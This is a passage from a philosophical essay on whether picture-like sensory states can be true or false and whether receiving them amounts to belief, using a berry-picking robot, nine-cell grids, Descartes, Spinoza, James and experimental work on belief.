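| Millikan | A consumer whose past success depended on some condition, which is now absent | Wrong about the stone, if feedback from the gripper has selected its stored patterns |
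| Neander | A state that something other than its proper cause has triggered | Right about the stone; with a suitable history, wrong when a camera fault produces a match |
| Cummins | A target that does not fit the content | Wrong about the stone, if it applies a stored grid with the content "berry" |
| Hutto and Myin | Language and social practices of telling the truth | Neither right nor wrong; the reach simply fails |

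## Whether a picture-like state can be true or false

A stored berry grid fits a stone in some places and not in others, but a poor fit doesn't necessarily make the grid false, just as a hat that doesn't fit a head isn't false. One reason for premise (2) was that a grid of brightness values, however inaccurate, has no truth conditions and so could not carry a false belief.

Charles Peirce made a similar point about seeing in a 1903 manuscript available on FromThePage. To someone who says that an object is red and offers as proof that they can see it, Peirce answers that they do see something, but not *that it is red*, because that is a proposition and what they see is an image.

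A *proposition* is what a declarative sentence expresses and what a person believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a proposition determines a truth condition, and philosophers agree on little else about propositions. So asking whether a picture-like state can be true or false is asking whether its content is a proposition.

### One image, many sentences

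Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that images could not serve as thoughts. Suppose that thinking "John is fat" consists in having an image of John with a bulging stomach. The image also gives him a height and a posture, so it may fit "John is tall" and "John is standing up" just as well. But thinking that John is tall is different from thinking that he is fat, so something other than the image must determine which of these someone is thinking.

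The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives another of Fodor's examples. A picture of a man climbing a hill could equally be a picture of a man sliding down it. Fodor concluded that an image has no truth value until a description accompanies it.

These arguments owe a lot to Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* describes a picture of a boxer in a particular stance. Someone could use the picture to show a pupil how to stand, how not to stand, or how a certain man once stood in a certain place. The picture is the same each time, so it doesn't by itself determine what would count as getting things right.

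None of the three examples shows that pictures lack truth conditions. The image of John fits several sentences, but so does "John is a tall, fat man who is standing up", which has a truth condition and implies all the shorter ones. The example does show that an image can't easily represent John's weight and nothing else about him. The picture of the hill leaves open whether the man is climbing or sliding, but "the man is on the hill" leaves that open too, and it is still true or false. Sentences also depend on use, as the picture of the boxer does. An actor who shouts "The theatre is on fire!" during a play has not made a false claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege had already reached Fodor's conclusion in 1918, but philosophers now widely dispute it.

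### How a picture fits a scene

If a picture has a truth condition, there should be a rule that gives it. In *Semantics of Pictorial Space*, Greenberg (2021) bases this rule on geometrical projection. Projection starts with a viewpoint and a flat surface in front of it. A straight line runs from the viewpoint to each visible point of the scene, and the surface takes that point's colour where the line crosses it. Artists have long used this method to make accurate pictures. Greenberg uses it to interpret pictures, holding that a picture can have a certain arrangement of objects in space as its content only if the picture is a projection of that arrangement. He applies this theory first to realistic styles and treats caricature separately.

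Greenberg defines a *scene* as a possible world together with a viewpoint in it, and allows that a picture's content can be a set of scenes. His example is an 1860 engraving of Timbuktu, which shows two people sitting down, pigeons on a roof and a mosque in the distance. The sentence "two people are sitting down" leaves their posture open, but the engraving gives them a particular posture at a particular angle. The engraving leaves open what is behind the mosque, so its content includes a great many scenes, though it excludes many more.

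On this account, the image of John has a single content, the set of scenes that would project it. John is fat in all of them. He is tall in all of them only if something fixes the scale, such as a door frame beside him, because a short man close to the viewpoint can project the same outline as a tall man further away. Greenberg also distinguishes what a picture expresses from what someone uses it to convey. If you ask what I had for breakfast and I send you a detailed drawing, I convey that I had toast with butter and jam, although the drawing also expresses the shape of the toast and the position of the crumbs. Someone can likewise use the image of John to convey one fact about him, although Fodor was right that the image alone does not single one out.

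Greenberg's fuller account of accuracy has three parts. A picture's *singular content* consists of the particular individuals it depicts, and its *attributive content* consists of the properties and relations it ascribes to them. Its *target*, a term he adapts from Cummins, is the scene it is supposed to be accurate about. In a nineteenth-century print of the Great Sphinx, for example, the singular content includes the Sphinx, two pyramids and a rider, and the attributive content includes the Sphinx's missing nose and its position relative to the pyramids. The target is the view from one spot at Giza at one time. The print is accurate if those individuals are in that scene and have those properties there.

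A clumsy artist standing on the same spot would produce a picture with the same target but different content, so the picture could be wrong. A drawing of my office might happen to match an office in another city, but it is still inaccurate if it doesn't match mine. The model also accounts for the picture of the boxer, which has a target and can be inaccurate when someone uses it to report how a man stood. If a trainer uses it as an instruction, it has no target, because Greenberg assigns targets only to pictures meant to convey accurate information.

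Greenberg allows that a picture can have a target without an artist, since a camera's function can make the scene in front of the lens the target of a digital photograph. The berry robot's camera grid would then have a target too, although engineers gave the grid its function, as they do with a fuel gauge. If a faulty sensor put a red patch where there is only leaf, the grid would be inaccurate.

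The painted stone, however, would not make the grid inaccurate, because from the camera's position the stone has the outline and colour that the grid gives it. If the robot makes a mistake about the stone, the mistake must be in how it uses the grid. Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023), in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, argue that people can likewise use accurate, unedited pictures to make false assertions. An old photograph of an empty beach is accurate about the day it was taken, but a hotel might use it to claim that the beach is empty now. A robot would do something similar if its camera froze and it moved its arm according to a ten-minute-old frame.

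The robot's stored grids raise a different problem, because visible features alone can't explain what a picture depicts. Grzankowski (2015) points out in *Pictures Have Propositional Content* that colours and shapes that resemble Churchill also resemble a wax mannequin of him, yet some pictures depict Churchill and not the mannequin. On Greenberg's view, the artist's intentions and the picture's causes help to determine whom it depicts. By that standard, a stored grid that came from a real berry depicts a berry and not a stone. But it depicts only that particular berry, so it would be inaccurate about every later berry as well as the stone. To be accurate about new berries, it needs a more general content, and its appearance supplies only something like "red and round".

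### A picture with nine cells

With a small example, we can count the scenes. A camera looks straight down at a tray of nine squares. Each square is dark if it holds a berry and light if it doesn't. The camera produces a grid of nine cells, and each cell represents the square in the same position as having the cell's own shade. Here are one such picture and its target scene.

```
Picture      Scene

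■ □ □        ■ □ □
□ ■ □        □ □ □
□ □ □        □ ■ □
```

Nine squares allow 2⁹ = 512 possible scenes, if we consider only their shade. The picture fits one of them and rules out the other 511, including the actual scene. It has the wrong shade in two squares, the centre and the one below it, so its accuracy score is 7/9, or about 0.78.

To turn a score into a truth value, we have to choose a threshold, the lowest score at which the picture counts as true. With a threshold of 8/9, the picture counts as true of the scene it matches exactly and of the nine scenes that differ from it in one square. With a threshold of 7/9, it also counts as true of the 36 scenes that differ in two squares.

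| Score needed for "true" | Scenes the picture fits | Scenes it rules out | Verdict on this picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/9 | 1 | 511 | False |
| 8/9 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 502 | False |
| 7/9 | 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 | 466 | True |

An entirely light grid also gets two cells wrong in this scene, so with a threshold as low as 7/9 it would count as true, although it shows an empty tray. Both grids would then be true even though they differ on the centre square. A threshold of 9/9 avoids this problem, but if every cell had to be right, a camera with a million pixels would almost never produce a true picture.

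The robot's match threshold can't settle the question, because it applies to how closely the camera grid resembles a stored grid, not how closely either grid resembles the bush. How the robot uses the picture might be more relevant. If its gripper is wide enough, the robot can still catch a berry that is one square away from where the picture shows it. But then the same picture could be true for picking berries and false for recording which squares they were in.

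### Degrees of accuracy

The need for a threshold suggests that accuracy and truth are different. Crane (2009), in *Is perception a propositional attitude?*, accepts that perceptual experiences have content and can be accurate or inaccurate, but denies that they can be true or false. One of his reasons is that experiences, like pictures, can be more or less accurate, whereas truth has no degrees. So an experience's having an accuracy condition doesn't show that it has a truth condition.

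Kalpokas (2020), in *Perception as a propositional attitude*, agrees that the inference fails but denies that this counts against truth. A description of a room can also be more or less accurate, depending on how many of its propositions are true, and the same might hold for a picture or an experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Kalpokas suggests that the experience truly represents two lines but falsely represents their lengths.

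On this proposal, the nine-cell picture carries nine propositions, of which seven are true and two are false. The score of 7/9 is the proportion that are true, and we need a threshold only to judge the whole picture true or false. Grzankowski considers two ways to treat the whole picture. Its content might be one conjunction, which is false if any part is false, or the propositions might stay separate, with no single content to call true or false. He borrows an example from the philosopher Josh Dever: "Barack Obama, formerly governor of Illinois, is the 44th president of the United States." Obama was never a governor, but it seems misleading to dismiss the whole sentence as false.

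One difficulty is that pictures don't come divided into propositions. If we count rows in the example instead of cells, the score is 1/3, because only the top row is entirely right. If we count columns, it is 2/3. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn claimed that pictures have parts but no *constituents*, which implies that no division is the correct one. The score is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but the picture is still wrong under any division, because it represents the centre square as dark when the square is light.

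Kalpokas also considers the objection that a single part can be more or less accurate. If a light brown table looks dark brown to you, your experience is less inaccurate than if the table looked black. He replies that both experiences would be wrong about whether the table is light brown. Besides, the *sentence* "The table is dark brown" is closer to the truth than "The table is black", and both sentences are false. This is a good reply to Crane because it shows that something can be false and still come in degrees of closeness to the truth. But it doesn't settle how precise a picture's content is. If a camera records a brightness of 140 where the correct value is 141, we still need a reason to call the pixel false or near enough. If the robot's routine never treats those two values differently, that is some reason to say they have the same content for the robot.

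### What a grid cannot express

Crane's other main argument is that propositions, unlike pictures, stand in logical relations. Anyone who can express a proposition in words can also deny it, or join it to another with "or". Crane holds that nobody can do this with a picture alone. Mark Sainsbury similarly argues that a picture has no negation.

Swapping dark and light in every cell of the grid produces something like a photographic negative, which is not the negation of the original. The original fits one scene, so its negation should fit the other 511, but the swapped grid fits only one.

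Bertrand Russell, who originated one version of the argument from negation, did not think it prevented images from being true. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he used the example of a mental image of a window to the left of a door. We can instead picture the window to the right of the door, but we cannot picture it merely *not* being to the left. Russell still counted images like these two as propositions. He took them to be the simplest case of truth, since the image is true when the window and the door stand in the same relation as their images do.

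A system can represent some negative facts without using negation. In *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, Greenberg (2022) describes a dial that represents how much water is in a tank. Each 45 degrees stands for one gallon, up to four, so at 0 degrees the dial represents the tank as empty. But no setting represents only that the tank does *not* contain two gallons, which would be true if it contained none, one, three or four.

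If the grid's cells can also be blank, for squares that the camera can't see, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible grids. Each blank cell doubles the number of scenes that a grid fits, so that number is always a power of two, from 1 to 512. But there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, sets of scenes, and nearly all of them match no grid.

| Content | Scenes it fits | Can a grid express it? |
|---|---|---|
| The top-left and centre squares are both dark | 128 | Yes |
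| The centre square is not dark | 256 | Yes, with a light centre and blanks elsewhere |
| All nine squares are dark | 1 | Yes |
| The top-left or the centre square is dark, or both | 384 | No |
| The top-left and centre squares are not both dark | 384 | No |
| At least one square is dark | 511 | No |
| All nine squares are the same shade | 2 | No, since the two scenes differ in every square |
| The centre square might be dark | No set of these scenes | No |

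The grid can express "not" for a single square only because a square has just two possible shades. With three colours, "not red" would mean "green or blue", and no single colour expresses that. The grid can express "all" for the nine squares because it has a cell for each, but it cannot express that all ripe berries everywhere are red. Richard Heck noticed the same pattern with "or" in maps. The overlap between two maps' contents can presumably always be the content of a map, but their union cannot.

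Picture-like states fail to express "might" for a different reason. A blank centre leaves open whether the square is dark, but it doesn't represent that the question is open. Two trays can have the same arrangement of berries even if, for all anyone knows, the centre might be dark in one but not in the other, so the arrangement alone doesn't determine whether "the centre might be dark" is true. Engineers could use a cell's brightness to represent the probability of a berry, but this wouldn't express every uncertain state either. Suppose that exactly one of two squares holds a berry and each is equally likely to be the one. Two cells at 0.5, read independently, give a probability of 0.25 that both squares hold berries and 0.25 that neither does, when both probabilities should be 0.

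These limits rule out some false beliefs. A person can falsely believe that there is a berry somewhere on an empty tray without having any idea where. A system with only grids can falsely represent a berry in a particular square, but not a berry in some unspecified square. Nor can it falsely believe that a berry is in one of two squares, that all ripe berries are red or that the centre might be dark. Dominic Lopes adds that a picture can't show a tomato as red all over and green all over, although we can describe one that way in a sentence. A single grid therefore can't carry a contradictory belief. But the system also loses the corresponding true beliefs, and it can still be wrong about each square.

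Russell suggests a way around some of the limits. A person can *disbelieve* an image, and the disbelief is correct if the image is false. Suppose a system could reject the grid whose top-left and centre cells are light and whose other cells are blank. That grid fits 128 scenes, so rejecting it would be correct in the other 384, which are exactly the scenes where the top-left square, the centre square, or both are dark. Rejecting the grid would therefore have the effect of "or" without a picture that expresses it. But the system would have to keep the grid without treating it as actual. The grid would then be a decoupled representation, and the berry robot has none.

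### From limits to content

Grzankowski argues that limits on what pictures can express don't show that their content is non-propositional. Some languages reportedly lack words for certain numbers, so their speakers can't say that there are fifteen coins on a table, but their other sentences still express propositions. Similarly, a picture may express a positive proposition even if it can't express a negative one. He suggests that the limits may come from how pictures work. If a picture represents things partly by looking like them, that would explain why it can't represent a disjunction, since nothing looks disjunctive.

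Grzankowski also reverses the argument. Someone can point to Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's coronation and say, "This is not how it was." They seem to be negating the picture's content, and negation applies to propositions, so that content must be a proposition. An opponent could answer that "this" refers to a non-propositional content and "is how it was" ascribes a property to it. The spoken sentence would then express a proposition even if the picture did not.

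Against this, Grzankowski describes a person who points to a picture of a man jumping over a moving car and says, "That's possible." The remark is true if there is a possible situation in which the man jumps over the car. He infers that the word "that" stands for a proposition, which the picture supplies. But people also say "That's impossible!" while watching a magician, and a magic trick has no proposition as its content. The word may instead stand for a proposition that the trick or the picture merely brings to mind.

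 The word "that" may pick up a proposition that the trick, or the picture, merely brings to mind.

Crane also distinguishes *describing* a content from *being* that content. A sentence can describe what a picture represents even if the picture's content isn't a proposition. Kalpokas doubts that a sentence could do this properly. If an experience had only a content like "this red cube", which doesn't ascribe a property to anything, a full sentence would attribute to it a structure it lacks. But he concedes that even if Crane is right about describing, the distinction is compatible with both views of experience.

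Much of the disagreement depends on what a proposition is. If it is a set of possible situations, the nine-cell picture expresses one, because it divides the 512 scenes into those it fits and those it doesn't. Grzankowski is inclined to think of pictorial content this way. If a proposition must have a part for a subject and a part for a property, a defender of premise (2) can say that the picture expresses none. But the defender then has to explain why a false belief needs that structure, when the picture can be wrong about the centre square without it.

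### Maps

Maps seem to lie between pictures and sentences. Greenberg counts most maps as pictures, once we set aside their labels and symbols, because they show a landscape from above. The labels and symbols represent things by convention. In Greenberg's example of a seating chart, the names represent people this way, while their arrangement on the page represents where the people sit.

Elisabeth Camp argued in 2007 that a creature could think with maps instead of sentences. A map has separate, reusable symbols, and whoever can represent the lake as north of the wood can also represent the wood as north of the lake. Map-makers can extend the system, for example by drawing a slash through a symbol to show that something is absent. Camp accepted that maps remain poor at expressing general claims. A symbol has to go somewhere on the map, so it is hard to show that a lake exists without showing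 where.

Michael Rescorla pointed out in 2009 that a map can represent absence without a negation mark such as a slash. If a map marks some lakes, the absence of a lake symbol from a place normally represents that there is no lake there. The sentence "There is a lake at A4", by contrast, doesn't imply that there is no lake at A5. Rescorla concluded that putting a symbol on a map is not the same as applying a predicate to a subject, although he held that maps can be true or false. If he is right, a state can have a truth condition without having the structure of a sentence.

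This gives maps a limited form of "not" and "all". A map with three lake symbols represents the area as having only those three lakes, so it is false if there is a fourth. But an empty space can also mean that nobody has explored the place. A robot's behavior could show how it interprets the unmarked squares on its map of a berry field. It treats them as empty if it skips them when picking, and as unknown if it sends its camera to inspect them.

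With symbols, the robot can also be wrong about the painted stone. The camera grid is accurate about the stone because it represents only how things look from the lens. But suppose the robot writes a "B" at A4 on its map whenever it gets a match there, and later steers by the map. The "B" doesn't look like a berry, so it needn't mean "red and round". If it means "berry", the map is wrong about A4, however closely the stone resembles a berry. Whether it means "berry" again depends on its causes, function or history, and a robot that writes such symbols no longer has only sensory-like patterns.

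## Whether receiving a sensory pattern is already believing it

A cell in the robot's grid can have the wrong shade, but that may not make the robot wrong about anything. One reason for premise (2) was that a sensory-like pattern is not a belief about how things are until some further act accepts it. René Descartes held a version of this view. Baruch Spinoza, a generation later, held nearly the opposite view, that having an idea already involves affirming it unless the mind has another idea that prevents this.

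### Ideas and judgments

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641; English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2004), Descartes sorts his thoughts into kinds and asks which can be true or false. Some thoughts are like pictures of things, as when he thinks of a man, the sky or a chimera, and he says only these are strictly "ideas". Wanting, fearing, affirming and denying add something to the picture. Descartes argues that an idea considered in itself can't be false, because whether he imagines a goat or a chimera, it is equally true that he imagines it. A desire can't be false either, since he does want what he wants. That leaves judgments as the thoughts that can be false, and the most common mistake is to judge that an idea resembles something outside the mind. For example, his senses give him an idea of a very small sun, while astronomy gives him an idea of a sun much larger than the earth,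 and he is mistaken if he judges that the first idea resembles the sun.

The Fourth Meditation explains how such mistakes come about. The intellect only presents ideas, and the will accepts or rejects them. Because the will reaches further than the intellect, people can accept things they don't clearly understand. Descartes's remedy is to suspend judgment in such cases.

Descartes's comparison of the goat and the chimera proves less than it seems to. If someone believes that chimeras exist, it is true that they believe it, but the belief is still false. In the standard translation, which the philosopher Thomas Vinci quotes, ideas considered in themselves can't strictly be false provided that "I do not refer them to anything else". Likewise, a stored berry grid isn't wrong about anything while it sits unused in the robot's memory. But the comparison routine applies that grid to a patch of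 the bush, and the arm moves as a result. Descartes's argument doesn't settle whether the grid can be wrong when it is used this way. To extend the argument to that case, he would have to show that referring a pattern to something takes an act of will.

Descartes also made an exception that poses a problem for premise (2). His sensation of cold seems to present cold as something real and positive. If cold is only the absence of heat, he says, the idea deserves to be called false in a secondary sense, which he names *material* falsity. The idea represents a non-thing as a thing even before anyone makes a judgment.

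Kant wrote in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that the senses make no errors because "they do not judge at all", not because they always judge correctly.

### Silent senses

Charles Travis gave this view its best-known modern defence in "The Silence of the Senses" (2004). Wilson (2018) explains in *Are the Senses Silent?* that Travis's opponents think an experience has a *face value*, a particular way it represents things, which the perceiver can accept or decline. Travis objects that experiences are equivocal between different ways things could be. To adapt his point to the robot's stone, a well-painted stone looks just the way a ripe berry does, but also just the way a painted stone does. If the look alone fixed what the experience represented, the experience would have to represent the stone as both a ripe berry and a painted stone.

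This resembles the disjunction problem. Dretske and Fodor looked for a further fact that selects one of the contents, whereas Travis concludes that the experience has no content and that content arises only when someone judges. An opponent could say that the experience represents a long disjunction, such as "a reddish round patch, or a ball, or a tomato". Wilson notes that this would still give the experience a single face value, though Travis doubts that such a disjunction aptly describes experience.

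Wilson specifies that the kind of representation Travis rejects is representation *to* a conscious perceiver, who can recognise what an experience represents as so just by having it. Travis does not object when a scientist says that a state of the visual cortex represents its normal cause, and misrepresents when an electrode triggers it. The robot's grid seems much more like that state than like a conscious experience, so Travis's argument does not support premise (2) in the robot's case. He could deny that anything appears to the robot *as so*, which is a reason to doubt that the robot believes its grids, but he can still grant that the grids are sometimes wrong.

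Philosophers still dispute whether Travis is right about people. In *Phenomenology without Representation*, Raleigh argues that the opposing view, that experiences represent things, is not obvious and doesn't follow merely from the idea that the world looks some way to us. If Raleigh is right, defenders of that view need a further argument.

### When the illusion survives the correction

One such argument starts from illusions that people know about. In an Ames room, a woman can look nearly twice as tall as a man because the man is standing further away than he appears. People who learn this stop believing that the woman is so much taller, but she still looks taller to them.

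This case supports both sides. The observer's belief changed but the way the room looks did not, so the two are different, as Descartes would expect. But although the observer no longer misjudges the woman's height, it is still natural to say that the room looks a way that it isn't. If all error lay in judgment, correcting the judgment should have removed the error.

Travis can reply that the look is only misleading, as the car in the neighbour's driveway was, and that it no longer misleads someone who knows the trick. *Illusion and Content* (2005) criticises a similar attempt, by Bill Brewer, to explain the Müller-Lyer lines without content, and concludes that any account of illusion needs representational content of some kind. That conclusion is hard to avoid if we want to describe what is wrong with how the lines look, and not just what a naive observer would say about them.

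In *The Contents of Visual Experience*, Susanna Siegel builds a more general argument from cases like these. Suppose a blue fish in a tank looks blue but appears slightly to the right of where it is. We readily say that the experience is right about the colour and wrong about the place. We would also say that someone at home who hallucinates an airport is further from the facts than someone whose hallucination happens to match the scene in front of them. Siegel thinks the best explanation of these judgments is that experiences themselves are accurate or inaccurate. If they are, there must be conditions under which each one is accurate. She calls this the Argument from Accuracy.

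A follower of Descartes could argue instead that we are grading the judgments people would make *on the basis of* their experiences. Siegel takes this up later, after identifying a different flaw in the argument. The argument shows that experiences have accuracy conditions of some kind, but not that they convey those conditions to the person who has them. For example, every accurate experience meets the condition of being accurate, just as every blue thing meets the condition of being blue, but nobody can learn where a fish is from such a condition.

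Her second argument, the Argument from Appearing, therefore begins with what an experience does convey:

1. Every visual experience presents some properties as belonging to something. You can't see a cube without its seeming to have some shape, colour or position.
2. Things are as the experience presents them only if something has those properties.
3. So the experience has accuracy conditions, and it conveys them, because they come from how things look.

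Siegel explains the first step by comparing an experience with a hope. With your eyes shut, you can hope that there is a red cube in front of you. If there isn't one, your hope is unfulfilled but not inaccurate. When you seem to see a red cube, the experience presents the cube as actually there, and it is inaccurate if there is no cube.

Siegel's first step appeals to what seeing is like, so it may not apply to a camera. But the contrast with hope has a counterpart in the robot. Suppose engineers give it a second grid showing how the berry tray should look when full. This goal grid might match a camera grid cell for cell. The camera grid is inaccurate when it differs from the tray, but when the goal grid differs from the tray, nothing is inaccurate, and the robot adds berries until the two agree. Since the patterns are the same, how the rest of the robot uses them makes one a record and the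 other a goal.

Descartes was therefore right that a pattern by itself is not a claim about the world. But that doesn't mean a second, later act must make it one. The camera grid may count as a record simply because the robot's parts are connected so that the grid guides the arm's movements.

### The winged horse

Spinoza, in *Ethics* (1677), denied that believing an idea requires a second act after having it. He complained that people treat ideas as "mute pictures on a panel" and so fail to see that an idea already involves affirming or denying something. In his first example, nobody can affirm that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles without having the idea of a triangle, and nobody can have that idea without affirming this of it. He concludes that the idea and the affirmation are one thing, and that no separate will adds the affirmation to the idea.

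Spinoza then considers the objection, which Descartes could have made, that imagining must differ from affirming because a person who invents a winged horse isn't deceived unless they also grant that there is one. He answers with the example of a child who imagines a winged horse and perceives nothing else. Nothing in the child's mind excludes the horse's existence, so the child will regard the horse as present and be unable to doubt it. Spinoza says that perceiving a winged horse is the same as affirming wings of a horse. On his account, adults can think of winged horses without believing in them because they have other ideas that exclude such horses, or because they perceive that their idea of the horse is inadequate. He also treats suspending judgment as a perception, not a free act. In dreams, he points out, nobody can freely choose to suspend judgment about what they seem to see, though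 we sometimes do suspend it by dreaming that we are dreaming.

Descartes held that a mind starts out neutral and has to add belief, whereas Spinoza held that it believes from the start unless it adds something that blocks the belief.

Spinoza's view is harder to apply to a robot because by an "idea" he means a concept of thought, and he expressly excludes the images that form at the back of the eye or in the brain. A camera grid seems to be such an image. A Spinozist who says that the robot affirms its grids therefore has to explain why they are more than images, and the best available explanation is probably that the robot uses them to guide its arm.

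Spinoza also agrees with Descartes that imaginings, considered in themselves, contain no error. He holds that nothing positive in an idea makes it false. The child errs because he lacks an idea that would rule out the horse's existence. Spinoza adds that the child isn't *certain* the horse exists, because certainty is something positive and not merely the absence of doubt.

One idea can exclude another without being imagined. A robot with two cameras might receive one grid that shows a square as dark and another that shows the same square as light. Neither grid contains a "not", but the square can't be both shades, so each grid excludes the other. If such a conflict is enough to block an affirmation, the robot could withhold belief using only sensory-like patterns.

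### The candle

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James extends Spinoza's example of the child. He imagines a newborn mind whose first and only experience is of a lighted candle against a dark background, though there is no actual candle. James argues that this mind cannot help believing in the candle. We can set out his reasoning in five steps.

1. The candle is the only thing this mind has ever been aware of.
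2. To doubt a thing or disbelieve in it, a mind has to think of something else that conflicts with it.
3. So this mind can neither doubt the candle nor disbelieve in it.
4. A mind believes in whatever it thinks of and neither doubts nor disbelieves in.
5. So this mind believes that the candle is real.

The first three steps are persuasive, although the second is open to question. A robot doesn't reach if its match score falls just short of the threshold, even when no rival pattern competes with the first. Perhaps a mind could likewise hold back from believing in a candle merely because it was faint. James stipulates, without argument, that it makes no difference whether the candle is faint or vivid.

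In the fourth step, James assumes what Descartes would deny. Nothing contradicts a photograph of a candle, and the photograph doesn't believe in the candle. James would say that a photograph is not a mind. But then the absence of contradiction isn't enough to make the new-born mind a believer, and he needs to say what else is required. This is harder because, in the same chapter, he agrees with the philosopher Franz Brentano that thinking of an object differs from believing in it, much as it differs from wanting it. If so, the new-born mind might think of the candle without believing in it. Its inability to doubt shows only that it doesn't reject the candle. Davidson, who linked belief to the capacity for surprise, would deny that it believes anything.

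Later in the chapter, James offers a stricter standard. He says we count something as real in the practical sense only if it matters to our emotional and active life, and merely appearing is not enough. The new-born mind he describes wants nothing and does nothing. By this standard, the berry robot comes closer to believing in its berries than the new-born mind does to believing in its candle, because the robot at least acts on them.

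Even if the mind does believe in the candle, its belief may not be false. James says that when outsiders call the candle unreal, they mean that it doesn't belong to the world they know. The mind knows nothing of that world. In *The Psychology of Belief* (1889), an earlier version of the chapter, James explains that "the candle exists" means "the candle is in the same space as other real things". A mind with only a candle has nothing else to relate it to, so it can hardly hold that belief.

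James makes a similar point about dreams. If he merely dreams of a winged horse, the horse conflicts with nothing. But if he dreams that his old mare Maggie has grown wings in her stall, he has "dreamed a lie", because he has connected the wings to a horse and a place that he knows apart from the dream. In this report's terms, only the second dream has a target. The outsiders can call the candle belief false only by taking their own surroundings as its target.

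The robot's grid has a target regardless of what outsiders believe, because it guides an arm around an actual bush. The robot is therefore a better candidate for error than James's new-born mind, although neither can consider an alternative.

### Interrupting people before they can disbelieve

Descartes and Spinoza describe two designs that engineers could build. In a Spinozan robot, a match moves the arm unless another signal stops it, whereas in a Cartesian robot, the arm doesn't move until a second routine approves the match. The two may behave alike if nothing goes wrong, but if something interrupts the stop signal or the approval routine, only the Spinozan robot reaches.

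Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested this idea on people in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990). Participants learned what they thought were Hopi words from sentences such as "A monishna is a star". After each sentence, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone then sounded and participants had to press a button, which interrupted their thinking about the verdict. Later they had to say which sentences had been true. They correctly identified true sentences about 55 per cent of the time without the interruption and 58 per cent with it. For false sentences, the figure fell from about 55 per cent to about 35. The interruption also led participants to call more of the false sentences true.

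In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), participants read reports of two robberies, with false statements marked in red, and then recommended prison terms. Some also had to watch for a particular digit while they read. The false statements made a crime sound worse in one version and milder in the other. Readers without the extra task largely ignored the false statements, recommending about seven years for the harsher version and six for the milder one. Distracted readers recommended about eleven years for the harsher version and six for the milder one.

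These results fit the Spinozan design, but a Cartesian can explain them too. Perhaps the interruption made people lose track of the verdict, and they later tended to answer "true" because most of what they read is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) offered another explanation. Learning that "A monishna is a star" is false gives you little to remember, because you still don't know what a monishna is, whereas learning that "This man owns a television" is false tells you something unusual about him. When they repeated the interruption experiment with statements that were informative if false, the interruption no longer made people more likely to call the false ones true.

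Later studies challenged Gilbert further. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, found that people could reject false statements efficiently, even under an extra mental load, if they already knew something relevant. In another experiment, people had to give "yes" or "no" answers unrelated to a sentence's truth, and false sentences interfered with answering "yes". This suggests they had registered the falsity without trying to.

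Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013), in *Spinoza's Error*, tested memory for truth values. Participants studied trivia statements from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. Some of them learned beforehand how reliable each source was. They were better than a control group at remembering which statements came from the always-right and always-wrong sources, but not which came from the source that was right half the time. Their memory was equally good for true and false statements, both after twenty minutes and after a week. If people stored a mark only for falsity, as Gilbert's model implies, memory for the two kinds of statement should have differed.

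Together, the experiments give little support to the claim that understanding *always* involves believing. People do seem to accept some statements by default, mainly when they know nothing about the subject and would learn little from finding out that the statement is false.

They also bear only indirectly on sensory patterns. A sentence already expresses a proposition, and people usually encounter sentences as someone's assertions, so a habit of trusting speakers could produce the same results. Participants also have to remember a sentence, and whether it was said to be true or false, after it disappears, whereas the woman in the Ames room keeps looking tall for as long as anyone watches her. Spinoza also warned against confusing ideas with words. He thought people can deny something in words while their ideas affirm it, so a participant's answer may not show what their ideas affirm.

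### Beliefs that nobody endorses

Known illusions are a problem for Spinoza as well as for Descartes. The observer of the Ames room has an idea that excludes the woman's extra height, yet she still looks taller. Quilty-Dunn replies in *Believing in Perceiving* that the observer also still believes she is taller. He defends a version of Reid's two-part account of experience, in which the second part is a belief. The observer believes both that the woman is much taller and that she isn't, but endorses only the belief that she isn't, which governs what they say and most of what they do.

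His main reason is that perceptual beliefs form automatically. A person who sees a tiger believes it is there without first checking whether that fits everything else they believe. Such a check would be slow, and it is hard to see how anyone could search all their beliefs each time they opened their eyes. If background beliefs play no part in forming the perceptual belief, learning about the trick shouldn't prevent it.

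An opponent will say that a state isn't a belief if the observer denies its content and doesn't act on it. Quilty-Dunn answers that being a belief depends on what a state is disposed to do, and that other states can block a disposition. He adds that perceptual beliefs may have some of their usual effects even in known illusions, as when a realistic virtual tiger frightens someone who knows that it isn't there. A rival view attributes such effects to a *seeming*, a state that presents something as so without being a belief. He suggests that the two views make different predictions, because a belief can combine directly with other beliefs to yield a conclusion, or with a desire to yield an action, while a seeming would need a further state in between.

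Quilty-Dunn cites Gilbert's findings in support of automatic belief, but he acknowledges that apparently no one has tested whether people draw inferences from what they know to be an illusion. He proposes measuring how quickly people reject the illusory content. If they are slower than people who aren't seeing the illusion, that would be some evidence for his view, since they may be overcoming a belief. But a persistent seeming might slow them just as much, so testing whether they draw inferences from the illusion looks more decisive.

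Even if he is right, receiving a sensory pattern is different from believing it. On his view, the sensory state causes the belief, and the belief has a proposition as its content. A system with only sensory-like patterns might have the sensory states without the beliefs. If pictures can't have propositions as their content, the system couldn't have such beliefs at all.

### A system without alternatives

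The berry robot has no routine that approves its matches before the arm moves, and no second source of information that could override them. On Descartes's view, it therefore has no faculty of judgment and believes nothing. A Spinozist who counts its matches as ideas must say that it believes everything it represents, because it has no way to withhold belief from a match.

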